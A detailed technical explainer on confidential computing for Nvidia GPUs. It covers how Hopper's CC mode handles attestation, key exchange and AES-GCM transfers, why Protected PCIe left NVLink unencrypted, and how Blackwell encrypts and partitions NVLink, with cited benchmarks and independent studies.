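# Confidential Computing on Nvidia GPUs: What Changed from Hopper to Blackwell

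## What does confidential computing on a GPU protect, and how does it work?

Confidential computing keeps data private while a computer works on it. Encryption has long protected data in storage and crossing a network, but a processor normally needs readable data to compute on, and whoever runs an ordinary server can read that data. Confidential computing moves the work into a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. CPUs had such environments years before graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. Nvidia's Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) was its first with a confidential computing mode (CC mode). Early users got the mode in July 2023, and Nvidia kept it in the Blackwell generation (B200, B300 and RTX PRO 6000). Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* product page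 also lists Rubin, the next generation.

AI companies are interested in confidential computing largely because it can protect model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the file of weights can run the model without paying for the training. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, lists the security of model weights first of its two main reasons for running models with confidential computing. Developers usually protect weights by keeping them on servers they control and selling access over the internet, so customers have to send their data to the developer. Nvidia pitches CC mode as an alternative in which the developer ships the weights to machines the customer controls, the operator of those machines cannot read the weights, and the developer does not see the customer's inputs or outputs.

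Confidential computing aims to keep out the host, which is the operator's side of the server. The host consists of the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), the host operating system and the management tools. All of these are treated as untrusted, even though the machine cannot run without them.

### From encrypted file to working model

Suppose a developer sends an encrypted weights file to another company's data center but keeps the decryption key. The machine there must prove what it is before the developer releases the key, and most of the start-up sequence serves to provide that proof.

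The host first launches a confidential VM, a virtual machine whose memory the CPU encrypts and isolates from the host. This requires a CPU with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, without which Nvidia's mode does not work. Each VM's memory has its own temporary encryption key, which the host never sees, but the host can still withhold processor time from the VM or shut it down. The host then assigns the VM one or more whole GPUs, which no other VM shares.

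Next, the GPU has to start in CC mode. The host sets this mode with a command, which takes effect at the next reset. According to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), a lock blocks access to GPU memory during that reset until firmware has wiped it, and the firmware also sets up a firewall around the GPU. The host is untrusted, but its control over this setting does little harm because the VM checks the GPU's configuration later and should send it nothing secret until then.

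The firmware must carry Nvidia's signature. Trust starts from a key fused into the chip and from boot code that nobody can change, and each stage checks the next before running it. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an independent study of the H100, reconstructed the boot order by instrumenting Nvidia's drivers. A small security processor starts early and checks the code for the GPU System Processor, which manages the rest of the chip. That code comes with the driver, which runs inside the confidential VM and copies the code into unprotected memory. The GPU verifies the code's signature before running it. If an operator tampered with this copy, the GPU would fail to start.

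The driver and the GPU now need a shared secret, because the host can observe everything they send each other over PCIe, the connection between CPU and GPU. They establish one through SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry protocol for authenticating devices and agreeing keys, which uses a Diffie–Hellman exchange. The driver picks a secret number *a* and sends *gᵃ*, the GPU picks *b* and sends *gᵇ*, and each side can then compute *gᵃᵇ*. Someone who saw only the two messages cannot feasibly do the same. The driver and the GPU then derive separate keys for different purposes from this master secret. Gu and colleagues listed 44 keys for an H100, 32 of them for the copy engines, which move data in and out of the GPU.

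A Diffie–Hellman exchange alone does not verify that the driver is communicating with the GPU. The host carries the messages, so it could in principle pose as the GPU, agree on one key with the driver and another with the real chip, and read the traffic between them. To prevent this, the driver needs proof of the GPU's identity, which attestation provides.

Attestation is a signed hardware report that lets a remote party check the chip, its firmware and its settings before releasing secrets to it. On the H100 it works roughly as follows:

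1. The verifier sends a fresh random number of at least 128 bits, which the GPU must include in its answer. An old recording therefore fails.
2. The GPU returns up to 64 measurements, which are hashes of its firmware and configuration, and signs them with an attestation key.
3. The verifier follows a chain of certificates from the attestation key to the identity key in the chip's fuses and on to Nvidia's root certificate. It asks an Nvidia service whether anyone has revoked a certificate along the way.
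4. It fetches the values that Nvidia published for that driver and firmware version, and compares them with the measurements one by one.

According to Nertney, Nvidia destroys every copy of the private identity key outside the chip during manufacture. Gu and colleagues found that the verifier discards the root certificate it receives through the driver and uses its own copy, so that a compromised driver cannot pass off a fake chip as genuine. But nearly every link in the chain of trust depends on Nvidia, which issues the identities, publishes the reference values and runs the revocation service. A passing report shows that the GPU runs the firmware Nvidia intended, but not that the firmware is free of bugs. The report is also an obvious target for forgery, because everything after it depends on the result.

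Once the VM has the evidence, it can request the decryption key. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes the exchange for containers, the packaged applications that data centers commonly run. An agent inside the VM sends the evidence from the CPU and the GPU to a key broker, a service outside the VM that holds or can fetch the key. The broker forwards the evidence to an attestation service, which compares it with known-good values and can pass the GPU's part to Nvidia's own verification service. If everything matches, the broker returns a token, which the agent uses to request the one key it needs. The broker then delivers that key into the VM. The developer's protection therefore depends on the policy that defines which measurements of which software are accepted for releasing the key.

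The VM can now decrypt the weights inside its private memory, but they are still on the wrong side of PCIe. By default the CPU blocks every device, the GPU included, from a confidential VM's private memory. So the driver encrypts the weights again, this time with a session key, and places the ciphertext in a bounce buffer, a stretch of shared, unprotected memory that both sides can reach. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext, checks it, decrypts it and writes the result into protected GPU memory, which Nvidia calls the compute protected region. Results travel back the same way in reverse. (Blackwell also supports a direct route, using two PCIe standards called TDISP and IDE, which does away with the bounce buffer.)

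### What AES-GCM does to each message

The encryption on this route is AES-GCM with a 256-bit key. AES is a cipher that turns any 16-byte block into another block that looks random to anyone without the key. GCM is a way of using it on longer messages that also detects changes. For each message the sender takes a 96-bit initialization vector (IV), a number that must never repeat under the same key, and computes

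*Cᵢ = Pᵢ ⊕ AES_K(IV ‖ i+1)*

where *Pᵢ* is the *i*-th block of the message, *Cᵢ* the encrypted block, *K* the key, ‖ means joining two numbers end to end, and ⊕ is exclusive-or, which flips a bit of the message wherever the other input has a 1. The receiver computes the same AES output and applies ⊕ again, which restores the message. A probe on the bus sees only *C*.

The IV has to change because otherwise the same message would always produce the same ciphertext, and an observer could spot repeats without breaking the encryption. In Nvidia's current white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) call the cipher "somewhat vulnerable" to reuse of a key and IV together, which understates the risk. If two messages share both, then *C ⊕ C′ = P ⊕ P′*, so an observer who knows one message can read the other. According to the white paper, there are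 2⁹⁶ − 1 IV values available before the key must change, and Nvidia's software replaces keys automatically. At a billion messages a second, the values would last over two trillion years, so the practical danger is a counter that repeats by mistake.

Encryption alone would not stop tampering. Nertney and Mandakolathur worry mainly about silent errors, on the grounds that an attacker who alters ciphertext could hardly predict the outcome. For the formula above this is too optimistic. Flipping one bit of *C* flips exactly the same bit of *P*, so an attacker who knew where a given weight sat in the transfer could reverse its sign without ever reading it. The authentication tag prevents this. It is a short value that the sender computes from the whole ciphertext, the key and the IV:

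*T = GHASH_H(C) ⊕ AES_K(IV ‖ 1)*

GHASH is a checksum keyed with a secret *H*, which is produced by encrypting a block of zeros with *K*. The receiver recomputes *T* and compares it with the tag it received. If even one bit of the ciphertext has changed, the two tags should differ, decryption fails and the software gets an error instead of the data. Without *K*, an attacker cannot compute a matching tag for the altered version.

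A tag alone doesn't prevent replay, because a recorded message carries a valid one. Each end therefore keeps its own message count and advances its IV after every message. The receiver ignores any IV sent with a message and uses the next one in its own sequence. If the host resends message 57 when the GPU is expecting 58, the GPU computes the tag with the IV for 58, finds a mismatch and rejects the message. Gu and colleagues report that each channel on a copy engine has one such counter for each direction of traffic.

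Gu and colleagues dumped the H100's shared memory from the host's side and found some unencrypted data, although Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the bounce buffer "contains only encrypted data". In the channel that carries commands between the driver and the GPU System Processor, the contents of each command were encrypted, but the queue headers, sequence numbers, and read and write pointers were not. A host can use these to follow what the driver is doing, and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands by changing the pointers. The time a transfer took also revealed something about its size. None of this exposed weights, but the researchers could not confirm how the driver protects the path that weights take, because that part of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, is closed source. They acknowledge that their description of that path is informed guesswork. They reported their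 findings to Nvidia.

### Why the GPU's own memory stays unencrypted

Once the weights reach the GPU, they sit in its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in readable form. Nertney says the H100's HBM is not encrypted because the memory chips share a package with the GPU's processor, out of reach of the common tools for tapping a bus. The phrase "memory-encrypted AI workloads" in Nvidia's material on containers can be misleading, because it fits only the CPU's side, where the CPU encrypts the VM's memory.

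Access control protects the weights there. With CC mode on, the firewall blocks the host from reaching protected GPU memory over PCIe and hides most of the control registers the host would normally use to manage the chip. Gu and colleagues tested whether the registers were hidden by acting as an attacker and reading the H100's entire 16-megabyte register window four bytes at a time, which took about 4.2 million reads. With CC mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero. Another 1,042 locations, or 0.02%, still returned values. Nvidia does not publish what those registers do, and the researchers asked the company to explain why they need to stay visible.

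The GPU also restricts its own engines. Once a compute engine has touched protected memory, any attempt to access anything outside it causes a fault. Copy engines can move data out, but they encrypt it on the way. Technicians can normally reach nearly everything in a server remotely through its baseboard management controller, a small management computer, but in CC mode the GPU limits this access to basic health readings. CC mode also disables the JTAG debugging port. It disables the performance counters too, because they could reveal what a program is doing. Developers who need these tools can use a separate setting called CC-DevTools, which is not meant for use with secret data.

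This design slows data transfers but not computation. The compute engines run ordinary code on ordinary data, so raw computing speed and memory bandwidth match those of a GPU with CC mode off. Transfers between the CPU and GPU take longer because the CPU has to encrypt whatever it sends and each transfer goes through the bounce buffer. CC mode therefore has very little effect on the speed of a model that loads its weights once and then does a lot of arithmetic for each request, but it slows a job that keeps moving data back and forth much more.

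### Which attackers Nvidia has in mind

Nertney and Mandakolathur list five kinds of attack as in scope: software attacks, basic physical attacks, software rollback, attacks on the cryptography, and the rollback or replay of data. Software rollback means reinstalling an old version of the firmware with a known vulnerability. Nvidia once signed that version, so a signature check alone would not catch it. The attestation report identifies the firmware version, so a verifier can reject an old one.

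Nvidia's term "basic physical attacks" covers, for instance, the use of an interposer, a device plugged in between two components to record traffic on PCIe or the CPU's memory bus. The CPU maker provides the protection for the memory bus, and AES-GCM encryption protects PCIe traffic. However, Protected PCIe, Hopper's mode for eight GPUs, leaves traffic between the GPUs unencrypted.

Sophisticated physical attacks are out of scope. Gu and colleagues give the example of opening the chip package to probe the HBM, which is difficult and quite likely to destroy the chip. Nvidia does not precisely define the line between basic and sophisticated attacks, and its documents are inconsistent about it. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model*, written for companies that deploy a proprietary model on a customer's hardware, lists physical attacks among the things the system does not protect against, with no exception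 for basic ones. It also excludes side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from timing, power use and similar traces. A developer whose weights will sit in someone else's building for months should probably plan around the narrower promise, because the building's operator has full physical access to the hardware.

Denial of service is out of scope as well. The operator can cut the power, block the network or decline to start the VM, and encryption can't prevent this. These actions don't give the operator the model weights, because the temporary keys disappear when the VM shuts down or the GPU resets.

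### Theft from inside the VM

CC mode does not stop theft by code authorized to run inside the protected VM. The approved inference software has to read the weights to use them. If that software has a bug that lets an attacker run arbitrary commands by sending a specially crafted request, those commands run inside the VM, where the driver will move data out of the GPU and decrypt it as it does for the legitimate program. Attestation would not detect the attack, because it checks that the software matches the version the developer approved, and that version contains the bug.

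Nvidia acknowledges this and lists related cases: a malicious VM image, an application that logs its users' data, and a corrupt administrator of the attestation or key-release service. That administrator could approve the wrong measurements and release the key to an unprotected machine.

An attacker can also compromise the VM through flaws in the CPU's protections. The VM holds the weights before the GPU does and has full control over the GPU's configuration, so Gu and colleagues treat any compromise of the VM as a compromise of the GPU's protection too. They cite more than ten published studies of security flaws in AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX. CPU makers fix such flaws through firmware and microcode updates, which the machine's operator has to install.

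## What could Hopper's confidential mode not do?

Hopper offers confidential computing in two modes, and each has a drawback for serving large models. In single-GPU mode, a confidential VM gets only one GPU. In Protected PCIe mode, it gets all eight GPUs in an HGX server, Nvidia's standard multi-GPU machine, and the four NVSwitch chips that connect them. Both modes encrypt traffic between the CPU and the GPUs and pass it through a bounce buffer. But in Protected PCIe mode, the GPUs also exchange unencrypted data over NVLink, Nvidia's fast GPU-to-GPU connection.

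### Why large models need the second mode

The H100s in these servers have 80 GB of memory each. A model with 70 billion parameters doesn't fit on one at two bytes per parameter, because its weights take up 140 GB. At one byte per parameter they take up 70 GB, which leaves little room for the working data of each conversation, and larger models don't fit even then. Single-GPU mode can't split a model across several GPUs. When Nvidia released the mode for general use, it warned in its *Hopper Confidential Compute Release Notes* (2024) that assigning several GPUs to one VM would cause "undefined behavior". The limit was still in place in August 2025, when Nvidia's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* (2025) described it as temporary.

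A bigger model therefore needs Protected PCIe. Developers usually split such a model by giving each GPU a slice of every layer's weights. Each GPU multiplies its part of the input by its own slice, and the GPUs then add up their partial results:

*Y = X₁W₁ + X₂W₂ + … + X₈W₈*

The weight slices *W₁* to *W₈* stay where they are, while the partial results cross NVLink. This exchange typically happens twice per layer, so a model with 80 layers needs about 160 exchanges for each token (a word or part of a word) it generates. The model computes the exchanged values, called activations, from the user's prompt, so someone who recorded them and had a copy of the model could probably work out much of the text.

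Weights cross NVLink less often, because each GPU can receive its slice over the encrypted route from the CPU. But some software loads weights onto one GPU and copies them to the others, and some training methods split each layer across all the GPUs and reassemble it for each use. In those cases the weights cross NVLink unencrypted. Activations also reveal something about the weights, since an observer who collects enough of a layer's inputs and outputs can try to estimate its weights, though this would take far more work than copying them. A developer mainly worried about weight theft therefore has reason to check how the serving software loads the weights.

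Protected PCIe also rules out dividing the server. A model that needs two GPUs occupies all eight, and a cloud provider cannot give four to one confidential customer and four to another. Nvidia supports the mode only on air-cooled HGX systems with this layout.

### Who could read the traffic between GPUs

The host's software has no obvious way to read NVLink traffic, because the traffic doesn't pass through the CPU or its memory and the host hands both the GPUs and the switches to the VM. The switches matter because anyone who controlled one might be able to redirect the data passing through it. Attestation in Protected PCIe mode measures the configuration of the switches as well as the GPUs, according to *Announcing NVIDIA Secure AI General Availability*, Nvidia's post introducing the finished version of the mode. A switch with altered firmware or the wrong settings should fail this check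 before the VM receives any weights.

According to Nvidia's *Secure AI Operations Guide* (2025), programs in Protected PCIe mode can let one GPU access another's memory directly. This would be dangerous if the GPUs belonged to different customers, but every GPU on the links is assigned exclusively to the same VM.

That leaves people with physical access to the server. Attestation does not help against them, because it measures firmware and settings, and a probe attached to a wire changes neither. A user asked about this in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, and the reply confirmed that a physical attack could compromise data on NVLink. The respondent, apparently from Nvidia, pointed to three practical obstacles:

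- NVLink is proprietary, so equipment that can record and decode its signals may be hard to get. Equivalent tools for PCIe are common.
- The attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board to attach the equipment.
- The probe might disturb the signal enough to slow the system down or corrupt data, which the user might notice.

The respondent gave no test results for any of these obstacles and presented the first as an assumption. They would probably stop a technician with an hour alone in the server room, but they are less likely to stop an operator who owns the building and can practice on a spare server. A well-funded attacker might also get the equipment from someone who builds or tests NVLink hardware.

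Nvidia has changed its description of the threat. In 2023 Nertney named both PCIe and NVLink as connections an attacker might tap to read a customer's data. In the same passage of the 2025 white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur mention only PCIe. Nvidia promises protection in both versions against interposers on "buses such as PCIe and DDR memory", so it is unclear whether NVLink is included. Customers using Protected PCIe on Hopper should assume that NVLink is not protected.

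### The NVLink encryption that Nvidia planned

Nvidia's early documents on Hopper describe encrypted NVLink transfers between GPUs, but the announcement of Protected PCIe lists "NV Link encryption removed" among the changes. The dates explain most of this apparent contradiction, because the early documents describe a plan that Nvidia changed before release.

*Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), a March 2023 talk by engineers from Nvidia and Microsoft, set out the plan for transfers between GPUs. All the GPUs in a confidential VM would share a key for these transfers. A copy engine on the sending GPU would encrypt the data and write it over NVLink into a bounce buffer in the receiving GPU's unprotected memory. A copy engine on the receiving GPU would then decrypt it into protected memory. A firewall on each GPU would stop the others from reading its protected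 memory directly. The plan applied the CPU–GPU design to pairs of GPUs and treated NVLink as untrusted, like PCIe.

The plan was also more flexible than Protected PCIe. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud showed a four-GPU server in which one confidential VM used two GPUs, another used one, and an ordinary VM used the fourth. In a July 2023 paper, Nertney describes the same encrypted transfers, acknowledges that they reduce throughput, and warns that early releases might not support everything in the paper.

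The first general release, in February 2024, allowed only one GPU per VM, so it had no GPU-to-GPU traffic to encrypt. Protected PCIe appeared in Nvidia's June 2024 release notes as a separate mode with its own list of limits. Nvidia seems to have switched the mode off for a time after that, because it wrote in the notes for driver version 550.144.03 that support "has been re-enabled". It gave no reason. The finished version left NVLink unencrypted. Some early testers may have used the design that encrypted NVLink, which would explain why Nvidia wrote "removed", but none of these general releases included it.

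The misunderstanding persists in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, another thread on Nvidia's forum, where a user asked why NVLink encryption was so slow on Hopper. The reply was that Protected PCIe does not encrypt NVLink traffic, whereas Blackwell has encryption hardware built into NVLink itself.

Nvidia said it dropped encryption to improve speed. The forum reply on physical attacks describes Protected PCIe as "an explicit tradeoff between performance and security", made to meet customer demand. The announcement also gives performance as the reason, but it assures businesses, less accurately, that confidential computing spares them this trade-off.

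Without encryption, a program running on one GPU can read another's memory directly, which suits the small, frequent exchanges of a split model. Under the planned design, each exchange would have had to go through two copy engines and the bounce buffer. Nvidia did not publish the resulting delay, but with 160 exchanges per token, an extra 20 microseconds per exchange, for example, would add 3.2 milliseconds to every token. Slowing the links that much would have undermined the main reason for buying a server with NVLink, which would help explain why customers preferred the unencrypted version.

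Nvidia also dropped a plan for sharing a single GPU. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud described splitting one H100 into isolated parts with a feature called Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), so that several customers could use it confidentially at once, and Nertney wrote that every H100 would support this. A user in the forum thread *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU* noticed that the newer white paper no longer mentions it. The *Secure AI Operations Guide* lists MIG as unsupported. Another participant in the thread suggested that the hardware might be capable of it, but Nvidia's software doesn't offer it.

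### Limits in both modes

Several other restrictions arise because the GPU can't directly access the VM's private memory. Programs normally speed up transfers by "pinning" CPU memory, which fixes it in place so that the GPU can read it directly. A confidential VM does not allow this direct access. Nvidia's software handles some pinned memory by automatically moving encrypted pages back and forth, which is slower. It rejects requests to pin memory that a program has already allocated. Most AI software runs unchanged, but programs that depend on direct access need rewriting.

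Neither mode supports GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory without going through the CPU. AI companies rely on this feature to connect many servers into one system. In CC mode, data bound for another server has to go through the confidential VM first. Protected PCIe's fast links only connect GPUs within a server, so the largest model it can serve at full speed has to fit in the memory of eight GPUs, or 640 GB with these H100s. Hopper's confidential modes were built for much smaller jobs than training a frontier model, which takes thousands of GPUs working together.

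Hopper's confidential mode also makes it harder to run many small programs on one GPU. Each program that uses the GPU normally needs its own CUDA context, a workspace that holds its memory and settings. The first general release allowed up to 18 contexts at a time, because the copy engines have a limited number of secure channels. Nvidia's later guide says the maximum depends on the system. Confidential mode also doesn't support Multi-Process Service, Nvidia's usual tool for letting programs share a GPU efficiently. These restrictions would hardly affect a company serving one large model.

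Developers also lose tools for finding out why a program is slow. In the first general release, Nvidia's developer tools could record GPU activity but not run a debugger. The recording probably worked only in CC-DevTools mode, since, according to the later guide, firewalls block Nsight Systems, Nvidia's main profiling tool, in CC mode. CUDA's built-in timer is inaccurate in both modes, and Nvidia advises against using it.

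A dishonest host could start a GPU in the weaker CC-DevTools setting, and a customer who skipped attestation might not notice. With CC mode fully on, the driver won't run any work until the user or the attestation software marks the GPU as ready, but in CC-DevTools the GPU starts with this mark already set. Attestation would reveal the setting and fail.

The server's other parts have to qualify too. For Protected PCIe, Nvidia lists AMD's Milan and Genoa processors and Intel's Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids. A server with eight suitable GPUs therefore can't use the mode if its Intel processor is a generation too old. Nertney's 2023 paper also included Arm processors with Arm's confidential computing technology, but the 2025 version lists only Intel and AMD. Because of a bug in older versions of QEMU, a common program for running virtual machines (VMs), the host also needs twice as much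 memory as it can give to its VMs.

### Replacing encryption keys

The first general release could not replace encryption keys automatically, although both white papers describe software that does. To get new keys, customers had to shut down the confidential VM and start it again. Protected PCIe still had this limitation in August 2025. Nvidia warns that an attacker with full access to the server could record the encrypted traffic and try to break it, and advises customers to decide how much data they are willing to encrypt under one key.

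The risk of breaking the cipher this way is small. AES-GCM gradually becomes easier to distinguish from random noise as the number of 16-byte blocks encrypted under one key, *n*, grows. For AES, a standard upper bound on the attacker's advantage from this effect is about

*n² / 2¹²⁹*

Nertney put the speed of encrypted transfers between CPU and GPU at about 4 GB per second in 2023. A year of continuous traffic at that speed is roughly 8 × 10¹⁵ blocks, which would give an attacker an advantage of about one in eleven million in distinguishing the encrypted data from random data. At ten times the speed, the advantage would be about one in 110,000. The real figure is lower because the driver spreads traffic over many keys, and distinguishing the data from random is still far from reading it.

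A stolen key is the more realistic concern. An attacker who records the traffic for months and then obtains a key through some other flaw can read everything encrypted under that key. Replacing keys regularly limits how much a single key can expose. An operator using Protected PCIe can get the same benefit by restarting the VM on a schedule, but each restart takes the model offline and requires loading its weights again.

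### What later releases changed

Nvidia removed some of these limits in software. The August 2025 release was the first to support several confidential VMs on one server, each with its own GPU. Before that, a provider that followed Nvidia's supported configurations could run only one confidential VM on an eight-GPU machine, which made single-GPU mode expensive to offer. The VMs still can't combine their GPUs, so the change helps customers whose models are small enough to run on one GPU.

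By then, single-GPU mode on Hopper could also replace its keys without a restart and supported CUDA's interprocess communication, which lets separate programs share data in GPU memory. Protected PCIe still lacked both features, and Nvidia supported only its own library, NCCL, for communication between the GPUs in that mode.

Hopper still has the same two modes. Nvidia's *Release Notes* for its Confidential Containers Reference Architecture, a tested setup for running confidential AI software in data centers, list single-GPU mode and Protected PCIe for the H100 and H200. A Hopper customer whose model is too large for one GPU still has to use the whole server and accept unencrypted links inside it.

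## How does Blackwell protect traffic between GPUs?

Blackwell GPUs encrypt the data they send each other over NVLink. Unlike on Hopper, one confidential VM can therefore spread a large model over as many as eight GPUs without sending readable data between them. The owner of an eight-GPU server can also rent two GPUs to one confidential customer and four to another, which Hopper didn't allow either.

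Software support for encrypted NVLink arrived later than the chips. Nertney and Mandakolathur described the encrypted multi-GPU mode in August 2025, but NVIDIA still limited each confidential VM to one B200 in release notes from that month. In the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user who had given eight GPUs to a confidential VM complained that NVLink did not show up, and was told the feature would come in an upcoming release. A user later reported eight B200s working with full NVLink encryption on version 590 of the driver. In a 2026 post about inference speed, NVIDIA lists the feature as supported on HGX B200 and HGX B300 servers.

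### What Nvidia has and hasn't published

According to the forum reply, NVLink on Blackwell has cryptography hardware that works almost as fast as the link can carry data. Data doesn't have to pass through copy engines and a bounce buffer, as it would have under Nvidia's abandoned plan for Hopper, so a program on one GPU can still read and write another GPU's memory directly.

Nvidia has published little else about the design, and several of the missing details affect how much a customer can rely on it.

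It is unclear which cipher Blackwell uses for NVLink traffic, although AES-GCM would be the natural choice. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that Nvidia's GPUs use 256-bit AES-GCM "across all its ingress and egress paths", which include NVLink. But their statement also covers Hopper, whose Protected PCIe mode sends unencrypted data over NVLink, so it isn't enough to confirm what Blackwell does there.

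It is also unclear whether the hardware detects tampering. Nvidia names data integrity as a goal of CC mode, but the white paper describes authentication tags only in general terms and doesn't connect them to NVLink. Without tags, an attacker able to alter the signals could corrupt the model's answers undetected.

Nvidia also hasn't explained how the GPUs get their NVLink keys. The driver inside the VM already has a secure SPDM session with each GPU, so it could choose the keys and send them over those sessions without exposing them to the host. Nvidia has not confirmed that the driver does this, or said whether each pair of GPUs has its own key. Fabric Manager, the host software that decides which GPUs can reach each other, might also be involved.

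Changing keys often matters more on NVLink than on PCIe because NVLink carries far more data. If Blackwell uses AES-GCM, the *n²/2¹²⁹* bound also applies to NVLink. Under that bound, a year of continuous traffic at 510 GB per second with a single key would give an attacker an advantage of up to one in 670 in distinguishing the encrypted traffic from random data, compared with one in eleven million for Hopper's slower CPU–GPU traffic. Cryptographers normally want this advantage to be much smaller. In August 2025, Nvidia's software could not yet replace keys on Blackwell, even in single-GPU mode.

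The last missing detail is where the encryption ends. If it runs from one GPU to the other, the switches between them handle only ciphertext. If each GPU encrypts its traffic for the switch, which decrypts it and re-encrypts it for the next GPU, the switch holds readable data and customers have to trust it.

Two independent teams have tested NVLink encryption, but neither examined the signals on a link. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested a B300 server for Phala, a company that builds confidential computing software, and relied on the driver's report that encryption was on. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, assumed the security guarantee held and measured only its effect on performance.

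### One exchange between four GPUs

Suppose a developer splits an 80-layer model over four GPUs in the way described for Hopper, which is called tensor parallelism. The step in which the GPUs add up their partial results is an all-reduce. If the activations for one token are 8,192 numbers of two bytes each, they take up 16 KB. One common way to do the all-reduce is as follows:

1. Each GPU multiplies its part of the input by its own weights, which gives it a partial result of 8,192 numbers.
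2. The GPUs divide up the addition. One takes the first 2,048 numbers, another takes the next 2,048, and so on. Each GPU sends the other three the parts they need, 12 KB in total.
3. Each GPU adds up its quarter and sends the sum to the other three, which is another 12 KB.
4. Every GPU now has the complete result and continues with the next calculation.

On Hopper, someone recording all the links of a single GPU could read these numbers, including the complete result, because in step 3 the GPU sends one quarter of the result and receives the other three. The attacker would have to tap many wires, since each H100 spreads its traffic over 18 NVLink connections to the switches.

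On Blackwell, the same recording would contain only ciphertext. Two runs of the same prompt would give unrelated recordings, as long as no IV repeats.

However, encryption does not normally hide the size and timing of messages. Each message's destination probably also remains readable, because the switches need it for delivery. In this example, each GPU sends 24 KB per token in every all-reduce. If the GPUs process a 1,000-token prompt in one pass, each GPU sends about 24 MB per all-reduce, then only 24 KB for each token of the reply. An observer could use this pattern to estimate the length of the prompt and count the tokens in the reply, although this would be harder on a busy server that handles many requests together.

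Traffic from mixture-of-experts models might reveal somewhat more. These models send each token to a few specialized subnetworks, called experts, which are often on different GPUs. Traffic patterns could therefore show which experts processed a token, and that choice depends on the text. Nvidia hasn't said publicly whether Blackwell adds dummy traffic to disguise these patterns.

### Dividing a server between customers

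Nvidia calls a server's NVLink connections and switches a fabric. A Blackwell host can keep control of the switches and divide the fabric into partitions, whereas Protected PCIe hands the whole fabric to one confidential VM. The Fabric Manager guide (NVIDIA, 2019), which Nvidia has since extended to Blackwell, defines a partition as a collection of GPUs that may communicate with each other over NVLink.

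On Blackwell, a host program called Fabric Manager sets up routing on the GPUs and manages the partitions, while a newer host program, the NVLink Subnet Manager, writes the routing tables in the switches. Both programs reach the switches through a separate management device on the GPU board. To admit a customer, the host activates a partition, starts a confidential VM with that partition's GPUs and checks that the links are working.

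Yin and Wang found 15 partition definitions on their eight-GPU B300 server:

| GPUs in the partition | Partitions defined |
|---|---|
| 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 8 |

The groups are fixed, so the host can offer only four of the 28 possible pairs of eight GPUs, and a customer who needs three GPUs has to rent four. Activating or deactivating a partition took 10 to 20 seconds. Even small partitions can hold large models, because each B300 has 288 GB of memory. Two have 576 GB, almost as much as the 640 GB in a server with eight 80 GB H100s.

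Yin and Wang's most complete test used a confidential VM with two GPUs. Programs ran normally, each GPU could access the other's memory, and the driver reported that NVLink encryption was on. Copies between the GPUs reached 510 GB per second. Yin and Wang then ran two such VMs at once on separate partitions. Each VM could access only its own two GPUs, and neither could see the host's management devices for the switches.

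This shows that partitioning works when the host configures it correctly. Yin and Wang did not report any attempt by one VM to reach the other's GPUs, or any test with a dishonest host.

The researchers got less far with larger partitions. Two four-GPU VMs started side by side and passed GPU attestation, but a software problem on the VM side prevented CUDA programs from running. With eight GPUs, the researchers confirmed the layout of the links, but a bug in Fabric Manager blocked CUDA workloads, direct copies and tests of Nvidia's NCCL library. They also had to postpone the NCCL tests on two and four GPUs, and they never compared NVLink speed with CC mode on and off. They had the server for a limited time and ran each benchmark only once.

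Other tests cover part of this gap. Asad and Grunseid ran models on eight B200s inside a confidential VM, so the eight-GPU mode works on that chip. Nvidia's 2026 post includes B300 results for a model with 397 billion parameters at one byte each. The weights would not fit on one B300, so Nvidia must have used several, although it does not give the number.

Some software packages may not let customers share a server. The first general release of NVIDIA's Confidential Containers architecture included multi-GPU B200 support. But according to *Supported Platforms*, a draft NVIDIA page for that architecture, all the GPUs on a host must go to one confidential VM. A provider that follows this rule gets encrypted links but can't divide the server. Yin and Wang avoided the restriction by using dstack, a different system for launching confidential VMs.

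### What the encryption costs

Asad and Grunseid measured how much NVLink encryption reduces bandwidth on four B200s by running the same transfers with CC mode on and off. With CC mode on, bandwidth fell by 11–12% when copy engines moved the data and by about 18% when the GPU's streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the units that do its calculations, moved it.

The researchers report a 10% loss of speed for NCCL's collective operations, in which all the GPUs exchange data together, but their measurements show larger losses. All-reduce fell from 185 to 156 GB per second, or about 16%. All-to-all, in which every GPU sends different data to every other GPU, fell from 149 to 130 GB per second, or about 13%. The researchers do not explain the discrepancy, and the figures calculated from their measurements are safer to use.

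For plain copies, they report a total of 9,170 GB per second for one-way reads without encryption, but a B200's links carry at most 900 GB per second in each direction, so four GPUs could not reach that total at once. The figure is probably a sum over the 12 sender-receiver pairs. In that case, each pair averaged about 760 GB per second without encryption and 670 with it. Yin and Wang's 510 GB per second on the B300 is lower, but they used a different test program, and without a run with CC mode off, there is no way to tell how much of the difference encryption caused.

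The bandwidth loss may be a sign that Blackwell authenticates NVLink traffic, but it isn't proof. AES-GCM ciphertext is the same length as the original data, so encryption at full line speed would not by itself reduce bandwidth. Authentication tags do take up space on the link. If each packet carries a tag, some loss is unavoidable, and it would be greater for smaller packets, which might explain why transfers by the SMs lost more bandwidth. But encryption circuits slightly slower than the link would also reduce bandwidth.

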